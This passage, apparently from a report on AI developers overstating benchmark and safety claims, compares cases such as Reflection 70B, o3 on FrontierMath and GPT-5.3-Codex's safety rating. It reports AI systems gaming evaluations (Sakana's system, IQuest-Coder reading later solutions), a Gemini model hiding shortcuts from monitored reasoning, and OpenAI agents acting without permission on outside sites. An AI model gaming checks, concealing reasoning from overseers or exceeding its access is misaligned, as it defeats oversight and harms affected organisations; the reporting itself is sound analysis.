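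Ren Wu, the team leader, denied cheating. He told AIwire that the limit applied to each person rather than each team, so his paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. His reading is possible, because the rule on the upload page was that "you" could not make more than two submissions a week. But five people could then make only ten a week, and the organisers counted more than 40 in five days. Five people also would not need 30 accounts. Wu admitted that the team had twice exceeded ten in a week, and said he had apologised publicly because his managers asked him to.

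VentureBeat (2015) expected the affair to hurt Baidu mainly in recruiting, because it was competing with Google, Facebook and Microsoft for researchers. Any such damage did not stop Baidu from expanding in AI. By early 2017, it had hired Qi Lu, a former senior Microsoft executive, to oversee that expansion. Its revenue had fallen for two quarters in a row, but Fortune (2017) attributed this to a government crackdown on healthcare advertising.

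Wu also recovered. Yoshida (2017) reported in *Ex-Baidu Scientist Blazes AI Shortcut* that Wu was running NovuMind, a chip company with 50 staff that had raised $15.2 million in December 2016. He declined to discuss his dismissal, except to tell EE Times, "I think I was set up."

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the small AI writing company HyperWrite, announced the model Reflection 70B. He had adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.1 using training data from Glaive, another start-up, and called it "the world's top open-source model". According to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, he credited a training method that taught the model to notice and correct its own mistakes before answering.

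People who ran the model could not reproduce his scores, and some accused him of fraud. Users of the hosted version also noticed answers that seemed to refer to Anthropic's Claude, and suspected that Shumer and Glaive were passing questions to Claude. Five days after the announcement, Shumer wrote, "I got ahead of myself," and apologised, as Davison recounts in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, admitted that he could not reproduce the scores either, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*.

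Chaudhary published a fuller explanation nearly a month after the launch. He said that a bug in the evaluation code had mishandled replies from an outside service and raised some scores, mainly on the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the old and new figures:

| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected | Change |
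|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.9% | +1.0 |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | 91.0% | 89.0% | −2.0 |
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.2% | −4.0 |
| IFEval | 90.1% | 87.6% | −2.5 |

The average fall is only 2.7 points, but the error rate on GSM8K rises sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.8%.

The corrected scores came from Chaudhary himself, and many people did not believe them. He denied using Claude, and he released the model, its training data and his code so others could check. But he claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores, and Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, pointed out that at least four had changed. A Reddit user suggested Chaudhary could have spent the month training a new model to fit his story. Shumer had also failed to mention at first that he had invested in Glaive, though he said the amount was small.

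Both men said they still believed in the training method, and Shumer said he was continuing to work on it. They had lost the trust of many open-source developers, but nobody has estimated what that cost their companies.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, four months before releasing a version to the public. Its chief research officer said in a livestream that existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, and that o3 could solve over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Those settings use a great deal of computing power for each answer.

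OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's work creating the FrontierMath benchmark. The two disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's funding.

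Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set when it published the explanation, so the set could not have been used to check the December score.

An Epoch director said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that it broke the agreement. The critic Gary Marcus nevertheless called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", as Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch apologised, while OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about its training data when Meyer's article appeared. Part of the reputational damage therefore fell on the tester rather than on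 the developer whose score was in doubt.

Epoch published its own result for the released model on 18 April 2025, within days of o3's release. The score was about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. If both tests used about 300 problems, chance would almost never produce a 15-point gap. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had adjusted the released model to make it cheaper and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Epoch had also used an updated set of problems.

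Whether OpenAI overstated the result depends on the date. In December, a careful listener could tell that the 25% score required an unusual amount of computing power, and OpenAI's published results also included a lower score, in line with what Epoch later found. By April, OpenAI was selling a different version under the same name, and a customer who remembered the 25% would have expected too much of it. Meta had made a similar switch with Maverick, but it advertised the better version's score when it released the other one.

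Outsiders could not test o3 until its release, so for four months nobody could contradict OpenAI's higher figure. A developer that announces a score long before release delays exposure, and by the time it comes, the public may be paying attention to newer models.

The affair does not seem to have harmed OpenAI's relationship with Epoch, which it commissioned to produce harder problems. In September 2026, OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with the model's mathematical ability and reported a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

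### Six cases compared

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes low-level programs for Nvidia chips. Sakana claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, Import AI (2025) reported. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, one user instead measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, found a bug in Sakana's test code. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found ways to cheat the evaluation. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers," and promised a revised paper, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

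That same month, Elon Musk's xAI published a chart on which Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high at the AIME 2025 mathematics test. *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (Data Phoenix, 2025) explained that Grok's 93.3% came from asking each question 64 times and counting the most common answer. The chart omitted o3-mini-high's score under the same method. When each model had one attempt, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high, according to Techedt. An xAI employee replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too, which was a weak defence because OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models with one another.

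IQuestLab, which makes open coding models, claimed in early 2026 that IQuest-Coder-V1 had solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The test software was out of date and let the model look up the human solutions in each project's later history. IQuestLab reran the test with the official software and got 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. That is 26 fewer of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Outside users found the cheating in records of the model's work that IQuestLab had published. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing benchmark questions from the training data, which could not have prevented this error.

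| Case | Claim | Corrected figure | Who found the gap | Time to exposure | Response | Measurable loss | Later fortunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2015 | 4.58% error on ImageNet | None given | Contest organisers | 3 days (22 until they named Baidu) | Apology, then a dismissal | A year's exclusion | Kept expanding in AI |
| Reflection 70B, 2024 | 79.7% on MATH | 70.8% | Outside testers | Days | Apology after 5 days, new scores after almost a month | None measured | Founders continued with the method |
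| OpenAI o3, 2024–25 | Over 25% on FrontierMath | About 10% for the released model | Epoch AI | 4 months | Said the released model differed | None measured | New FrontierMath record in 2026 |
| Sakana AI, 2025 | Programs 10 to 100 times faster | No overall figure | Users and an OpenAI researcher | Days | Apology and a promised revision | None measured | – |
| xAI Grok 3, 2025 | 93.3% on AIME 2025, ahead of o3-mini-high | Behind o3-mini-high on one attempt | Online critics | Days | Accused OpenAI of similar charts | None measured | Musk's AI company went public by July 2026 |
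| IQuest-Coder, 2026 | 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | Outside users | Days | Reran the test and corrected the score | None measured | 124,143 downloads in one month |

### Who paid, and how much

Only Baidu suffered a measurable loss, which was access to the contest server. The organisers could impose this because they controlled the server. In the other five cases, no one could exclude the developer from anything important.

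A quick correction may soften the penalty, and IQuest-Coder is the best example. The download page for IQuestLab's *IQuest Coder V1 40B Instruct* shows the corrected score, a link to a clarification, and 124,143 downloads, so users had clearly not abandoned the model. But the page gives no figure from before the correction, and downloads of a free model can come from automated systems or curious people. OpenAI and xAI also suffered no visible loss, though they defended their figures instead of correcting them. At Baidu, Wu lost his job despite the company's early apology.

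Developers with an innocent explanation can also correct a result faster than those without one. IQuestLab could point to a known fault in test software, rerun the benchmark and publish a new score. Chaudhary needed almost a month, and people used the delay as evidence against him. If IQuestLab kept more trust, it may be because its mistake was easier to understand.

If a prompt apology does remove most of the penalty, reputation deters overstatement less. A launch gets most of its attention in the first few days, so a developer could benefit from an inflated score and correct it once somebody objects. Nothing suggests that IQuestLab or Sakana planned this, but a smaller penalty would also give developers less reason to check their results before publishing.

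Individuals seem to have lost more than firms in at least two cases. Wu lost his job while Baidu lost a year of contest entries, and after Llama 4, by Yann LeCun's account, Meta's chief executive sidelined the staff involved. VentureBeat thought Baidu needed to protect its reputation while it was recruiting engineers, which gave it a reason to punish Wu harshly. But Baidu acted only after the organisers had named it in public, so an ambitious engineer elsewhere might conclude that the danger lies in embarrassing the company rather than in breaking the rules. Wu's next company also shows that a dismissal need not end a career.

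Small developers may lose more than large ones, but the evidence is thin. Reflection's scores fell by an average of 2.7 points and its makers faced accusations of fraud, while o3's score fell by 15 points and OpenAI faced a few weeks of criticism. Millions of people already used OpenAI's products, so they learned little about the company from one bad score. That would fit Armour and colleagues' finding that large British firms lost less when regulators penalised them. But Reflection's makers also faced a much worse suspicion, that their model was really somebody else's. And IQuestLab, which is far smaller than OpenAI, seems to have suffered little harm.

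Later success is also a poor measure of the harm done by exposure. OpenAI and Musk's company grew during a boom in which nearly every leading developer grew, and either might have grown faster without the criticism. The best-documented cases are also those in which the developer survived, because a large company leaves a public trail of new models and share sales, while a start-up that quietly fails to raise money leaves almost none.

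### Did overstatement become rarer after Llama 4?

Four of the six cases date from the seven months before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and only one from the 20 months since. The steepness of this fall depends on which cases one counts, since adding the contaminated scores of the German model Soofi S brings the later total to two. Older cases have also had more time to become standard examples that journalists repeat, as Fortune still does with Llama 4.

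A change in the number of cases means little unless we also know the number of launches, and developers publish far more results than they used to. Nobody has taken a random sample of launch claims from before and after April 2025 and checked them all.

Some later launches look more candid. In August 2026, xAI published a table for Grok 4.6 that compared four models on ten benchmarks, and a competitor had the best score on seven, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026). A footnote said that xAI had used the best available score for each rival. The table is a clear improvement on the Grok 3 chart. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.3.

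OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is harder to judge. The company published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to trace the changes:

| Result | First version | By about 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
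| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Anthropic's model grew from about 10 points to 20 and then shrank to 15 as the Anthropic model's score changed. Every FrontierMath score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41, so the test probably had 41 problems. If so, the Anthropic model's drop from 87.8% to 78% came from only four problems.

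OpenAI said it made the changes so that the figures would be its best estimates of how the available models perform. Some of the changes did not help Astra. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity score, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. It was considering reversing that change because the higher score came from a setting that customers could not buy. OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare test. A benchmark specialist at Snorkel AI told Forlini that late changes are common and that developers should explain them. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, saying that Astra's system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

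The bigger issue at that launch was the harness. OpenAI reported 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the test of novel problems. ARC Prize confirmed a score of 99.9% with an especially powerful harness but measured 63% with its standard one. That 37-point gap is more than twice o3's gap on FrontierMath. OpenAI did print a warning that its scores were "the maximum at any effort" and added footnotes to individual results. In December 2024, it had given the equivalent warning for o3 in a livestream. OpenAI still chose the most favourable conditions for its headline scores, but it now said so in writing, where a careful reader could find it.

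If that is typical, criticism of earlier launches led developers to disclose more but not to publish less flattering numbers. Better disclosure reduces overstatement as long as readers see it. But one launch from each of three companies is far too little to establish a trend, and all three companies had strong models at the time.

### Why exposed cases cannot measure deterrence

A list of exposed cases includes only overstatements that reputation failed to prevent. When a developer decides not to publish an inflated score because it judges the risk too high, outsiders don't learn of it.

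Suppose that developers would overstate N results if they had no reputation to lose. Let d be the share that the fear of exposure prevents, and q the chance that somebody exposes each of the rest. The expected number of exposed cases is

N × (1 − d) × q.

The same number can come from very different situations. If N is 200, each row of this table produces six exposed cases:

| Share deterred (d) | Chance of exposure (q) | Results overstated | Cases exposed |
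|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 200 | 6 |
| 50% | 6% | 100 | 6 |
| 90% | 30% | 20 | 6 |

Reputation prevents no overstatements in the first row and nine in ten in the last. Someone who saw only the six cases could not tell which situation was real.

Changes in the number of exposed cases over time are just as ambiguous. If the number halves, developers may have become more honest, or they may have become harder to check, as Meta did when it stopped releasing its best models for download. If testers become twice as good at finding overstatements and developers respond by making half as many, the number stays the same even though deterrence has improved.

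The list also misrepresents which overstatements are common. Outsiders exposed Reflection and IQuest-Coder because they could run the model or read its output, and the ImageNet organisers had records from their own server. None of the six cases involved a developer that ran many benchmarks and hid the bad results. That may be the most common form of overstatement, but it leaves little evidence for outsiders to find.

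Other doubtful claims are forgotten before they become well-known cases. Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection* describes a familiar sequence in which people fail to replicate an impressive result and then never discuss it again.

In June 2026, the French AI company Mistral made a claim that has attracted much less attention than Reflection did. Its launch post for OCR 4, a model that turns documents into text, lists "the top overall score on OlmOCRBench (85.20)" among its highlights. Further down, Mistral says only that this was the best score among the models it had tested. CodeSOTA's *Chandra 2* lists a score of 85.9%, dated three months before the launch, for a different model, and the model card *Infinity Parser2 Pro* gives 87.6% for another.

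Mistral measured all its competitors itself, so it may have obtained lower scores for those two models, or it may not have tested them. It also warned at length that the benchmark marks some correct answers wrong. The highlight was still on its website in late August. The claim is at worst a mild overstatement, because a careful reader would find the qualification, but a list of scandals would leave out many claims like it.

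Such a list can also miss penalties. In the Hacker News discussion *Mistral OCR 4*, one commenter was "hesitant to even benchmark this one again" because earlier versions had fallen short of Mistral's claims. Another thought the same of the earlier versions but found real improvement in a few samples. If many potential customers think like the first commenter, Mistral is losing business over its reputation without any scandal. That loss could deter a developer from overstating results, but a study that starts from exposed cases would not count it.

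Checking a random sample of published results would find overstatements that nobody had exposed, but it would not show how many more there would have been without the fear of exposure. Estimating that would require comparing results that carry different risks of exposure, such as a developer's scores on benchmarks that outsiders regularly rerun and on benchmarks that only the developer can run. If only the scores on the private benchmarks were inflated, fear of exposure would be a likely reason, but outsiders would need access to those benchmarks to check.

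The sample would also have to be fairly large. Epoch AI reran eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond and found no significant inflation. Even if a rerun could detect every overstatement and the eight were a random sample, that result would be consistent with up to 31% of developers overstating their scores, at 95% confidence. With 100 reruns and no overstatements, the limit would fall to about 3%.

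## Disputed safety claims and model cards

A developer's claim that a model is safe enough to release is much harder to check than a benchmark score. It depends on test results, a threshold for acceptable danger, and a judgement about whether the model exceeds that threshold. Honest experts can read the same results and disagree about whether it does.

Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests. Developers often test dangerous abilities on versions of a model that don't refuse requests, which the public can't get. They also keep some test questions secret because the answers could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

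A developer selling a model for security work wants it to score well on hacking exercises, but in a safety report a high score is a sign of danger. The developer can make the model look safer than it is by not trying very hard to get it to perform well in testing.

### From a test to a published conclusion

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. The company classifies its models under its own published rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model rated "High" in cybersecurity is roughly one that could meaningfully help people carry out real attacks, and OpenAI has promised not to release such a model without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Getting from tests to a published conclusion took several steps, and at each of them any developer could make its model look too safe:

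| Step | What OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex | How a developer could overstate safety |
|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | Used its "High" category for cybersecurity | Set the threshold so high that serious harm falls below it |
| Choose the tests | Used stand-ins for abilities it could not measure directly | Pick tests that miss the ability that matters |
| Run the tests | Put the model through its own testing process | Give the model poor tools or too little time |
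| Compare with the threshold | Treated the model as High without definitive evidence | Treat a borderline result as a pass |
| Decide on safeguards | Added protections against misuse | Read its own rules narrowly |
| Publish | Issued a system card | State the conclusion without its qualifications |

The testers' effort matters most when the model's true ability is close to the threshold. Suppose a developer gives a model 20 hacking exercises and rates it High if it solves at least ten. With good tools, the model has a 60% chance of solving each exercise, so it will fall short of ten about 13% of the time. If worse tools cut that chance to 45%, it will fall short about 59% of the time. The developer can report the score accurately in both cases, and readers have no reason to doubt it unless they know how hard the testers tried. Only about one in eight of the documents that Angulo and colleagues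 examined included that information.

Comparing a model with the threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI had described an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but short of High, and expected later models to cross the threshold soon. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but treated it as High anyway. The two labels therefore differ at least partly because OpenAI decided to be careful.

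The High rating brought extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and set up automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking. These measures guard against people misusing the model but do much less to address the risk that the model itself will misbehave. Critics soon accused OpenAI of neglecting that risk.

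### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the accusation within days of the launch. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. If the group was right, OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

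OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts had confirmed this.

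Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding about autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the episode "especially embarrassing" because OpenAI could write whatever rules it liked.

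OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the model's long-range autonomy. It also lacked definitive evidence about the model's hacking ability, but there it assumed the model might be dangerous and added safeguards. It did not make the same cautious assumption about autonomy, which would have required more safeguards. There may be good technical reasons for the difference. Still, the same system card said the model could "take on long-running tasks" involving research and tools. A long programming job need not involve the kind of autonomy the framework covers, but customers and safety experts were reading rather different descriptions of the model.

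The accusation is mainly that OpenAI broke a commitment. It would also be an accusation of overstatement if OpenAI's conclusion on autonomy went further than its evidence. OpenAI used the careful phrase "did not demonstrate" and disclosed that it relied on proxy tests and expert opinion, so a careful reader could see that the evidence was limited. Someone reading quickly might still take the phrase to mean that the model could not work alone for long.

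The dispute had no clear result at the time. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher in the article and changed the headline to show that the company disputed the claim. Reporters could treat IQuestLab's coding score error as a fact after the company corrected it, but in this case they had an allegation and a denial, and most customers could not tell which was right.

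### The resignation of David Robinson

Eight months later, David Robinson, a former employee who had helped draft the framework, publicly criticised OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

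Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable, and that AI companies should instead work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, according to quotations in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026).

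OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It said it was improving the security of its research, training models to complete tasks responsibly, and working more with outside evaluators. The reply answers part of the complaint about speed but doesn't address whether staff had enough time to test each model properly.

Robinson accused OpenAI of taking too little care, not of publishing false results, but his criticism bears on how much its safety reports can establish. He called the industry's measures of how well models "match human values" coarse, and conclusions drawn from coarse measures can easily sound more precise than they are. He also wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. If testers were equally short of time, they could have missed dangerous abilities without anyone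 intending to hide them, although Robinson gave no example of this.

He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. His view deserves some weight because he knew how the reports came about. He concluded that companies need "stronger incentives for safety" from outside. OpenAI already had plenty of critics, so he evidently thought bad publicity was not enough.

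### Model cards that came late or not at all

A developer that publishes no safety report makes no claim for outsiders to dispute. In 2025, three leading developers launched models without one:

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short model card on 16 April, with a fuller report later | The first release was experimental |
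| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A model card on 20 August | An adviser said xAI had run dangerous-capability tests |

Google's explanation that the model was "experimental" was weak because the public could already use it. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

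OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The model was not its most capable, and two days later OpenAI launched a stronger one, o3, with a system card. Writing a full report on every minor release would take staff away from the models that matter most. But OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models and therefore required a public report.

xAI advertised the benchmark scores of Grok 4, then its flagship model, at launch but released no safety documentation with it. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. He worked for a competitor and had an interest in criticizing xAI, but anyone could verify that the documentation was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside xAI could assess those tests until the results came out six weeks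 after the launch.

All three were omissions, and Google may also have broken a commitment. None was an overstatement as defined here, because an overstatement requires a published result or conclusion. People may have assumed that a well-known company would not release a model that had failed its safety tests, but the company had not told them so.

A developer with a worrying result can also easily avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing until after the launch. Critics will then object to the delay, which is much less alarming than the result might have been. There is no evidence that Google or xAI delayed for this reason. Both eventually published, which may have been partly a response to criticism or may have been their plan all along.

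### Have developers become more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers disclosed especially little about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

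Stanford HAI concludes that AI companies became less transparent, but the 18-point fall in the average index score probably exaggerates the change. In 2025 the index used revised questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Harder questions or low-scoring newcomers could lower the average even if no company disclosed less. The index also measures disclosure in general, so a developer could score badly for disclosing nothing about its data even if it reported its safety tests in full.

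Stanford HAI found that almost all the leading developers publish scores on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar qualities remains sparse. This fits what Baack and colleagues saw in launch announcements.

Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades for normal use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, but every model did worse when testers tried to trick it into breaking its rules. A developer that published only the grade for normal use would overstate its model's safety if readers assumed the grade also covered determined attackers.

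The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices and openness. Anthropic scored highest in both 2025 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, with a C+. The grades reflect the opinions of the institute's reviewers, but they suggest that even the best developer in the industry could fall well short of what safety experts wanted.

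### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic's good standing did not protect it from public criticism. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by a large group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

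The signatories included people who rarely agree about AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, advocates of open models and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, the chair of the Future of Life Institute, signed even though his institute had ranked Anthropic first. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic's top-ranked grade was only a C+.

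The statement's most specific charge was that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause without waiting for competitors to do the same. The word "quietly" is questionable, because the change drew news coverage and criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In her view, the company had always given too little attention to the harm that existing chatbots do.

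Anthropic had answered a similar attack in September, when Jacob Coxon, a departing researcher, accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and said it had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. But the policy was weaker than it had been a year earlier, and someone who remembered the old version could have thought Anthropic was still bound to pause unilaterally.

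That is about as close as this dispute comes to overstatement. The signatories objected to a broken commitment and to a contrast between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. They did not challenge any of the company's test results or the conclusions in its model cards, including the Opus 5 system card.

Some of the critics had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, a signatory, had co-founded xAI, which launched Grok 4 without a model card. Hendrycks, who had defended xAI's testing of that model, runs the Center for AI Safety. These interests do not make the charges untrue, and many signatories had no such ties, but an investor could reasonably have wondered why the statement was about only Anthropic when its introduction described Anthropic's rivals as taking part in the same race.

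The signatories answered that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They held it to a higher standard because it had claimed one. A developer with no reputation for safety would have escaped this criticism, so developers have less reason to build one. But a company that already has such a reputation has more to lose from breaking its promises, and that potential loss is supposed to deter it from doing so.

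The share sale succeeded despite the statement. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, while US share indexes fell to seven-month lows. The shares might have risen further without the statement, but investors had known about the weakened policy for nine months, so they learned little about the company from a new denunciation of it.

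Anthropic's critics in the safety movement seem to have reacted more strongly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split in which the company was losing allies who had helped make it. Whether their disapproval harms Anthropic depends on how much it still needs them.

### When developers publish bad news

Developers sometimes publish findings that make their own models look worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that during training it had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts (ways of getting good marks without doing the task properly), but had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

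If Google had published only the first figure, its safety result would have been accurate and impressive but misleading. Only Google had the records of the training run, so outsiders could not have caught the omission, and the threat of exposure cannot have forced Google to publish. However, the finding was not very damaging. Google cited the accident as a reason for its usual policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

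That autumn, OpenAI reported that its agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had acted without permission on other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI searched its records for more incidents and notified the government of New South Wales that its agents had accessed a state website, the sixth Australian government site covered by such a notice.

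These disclosures were less voluntary than Google's. Website owners may have their own logs of who visited and what they did, and at least one affected organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, said it believed that OpenAI's agents had made unapproved edits to its wikis. A developer that others could expose has good reason to speak first. Its candour then shows that the risk of exposure can prompt disclosure, but not that the developer would have reported incidents nobody else could discover.

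Some of the most candid remarks came from Anthropic's employees and exposed the company to more alarming headlines than any model card would have. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than humans, according to Fortune (2026).

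### Does candour pay?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why firms might publish bad results without being forced to. Suppose five developers have measured how often their models comply with harmful requests, and the rates are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If none of them publish, customers can only assume the average, 21%, for each. The three developers with lower rates therefore gain by publishing. Customers then assume 35% for the other two, so the developer with 30% publishes as well, and customers can infer the last developer's rate from its failure to publish.

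In practice, developers leave out a great deal, as the transparency index indicates. The argument works only if customers know that a developer has run a particular safety test, notice that the result is missing and care enough to act, and few customers can know which tests were run. Developers also use different tests, so a customer who sees one company's rate of 20% may have nothing to compare it with.

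The argument also does not explain why a developer with the worst result would publish it, as Meta did for Muse Spark on AgentHarm. After Llama 4, Meta may have wanted to be known for honesty so that people would believe its good results too.

Anthropic's experience is some evidence that a reputation for taking safety seriously helps shield a company from criticism. Fortune noted that, before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had largely escaped the rebukes that critics aimed at OpenAI. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of candour, because the two companies had also behaved differently in other ways. The protection was also limited, since critics targeted Anthropic two months later.

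Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could hurt its business. Its share prospectus warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the danger was large. But a developer deciding whether to speak openly about risk has to consider that doing so may annoy politicians, even if it impresses customers.

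Bad safety news can serve as advertising. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity, he was giving a warning but also telling programmers that the model was unusually good. A developer gains less from admitting that its safeguards failed or that its tests were poor, so such admissions are better evidence of candour.

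### Do harms to strangers go unpunished?

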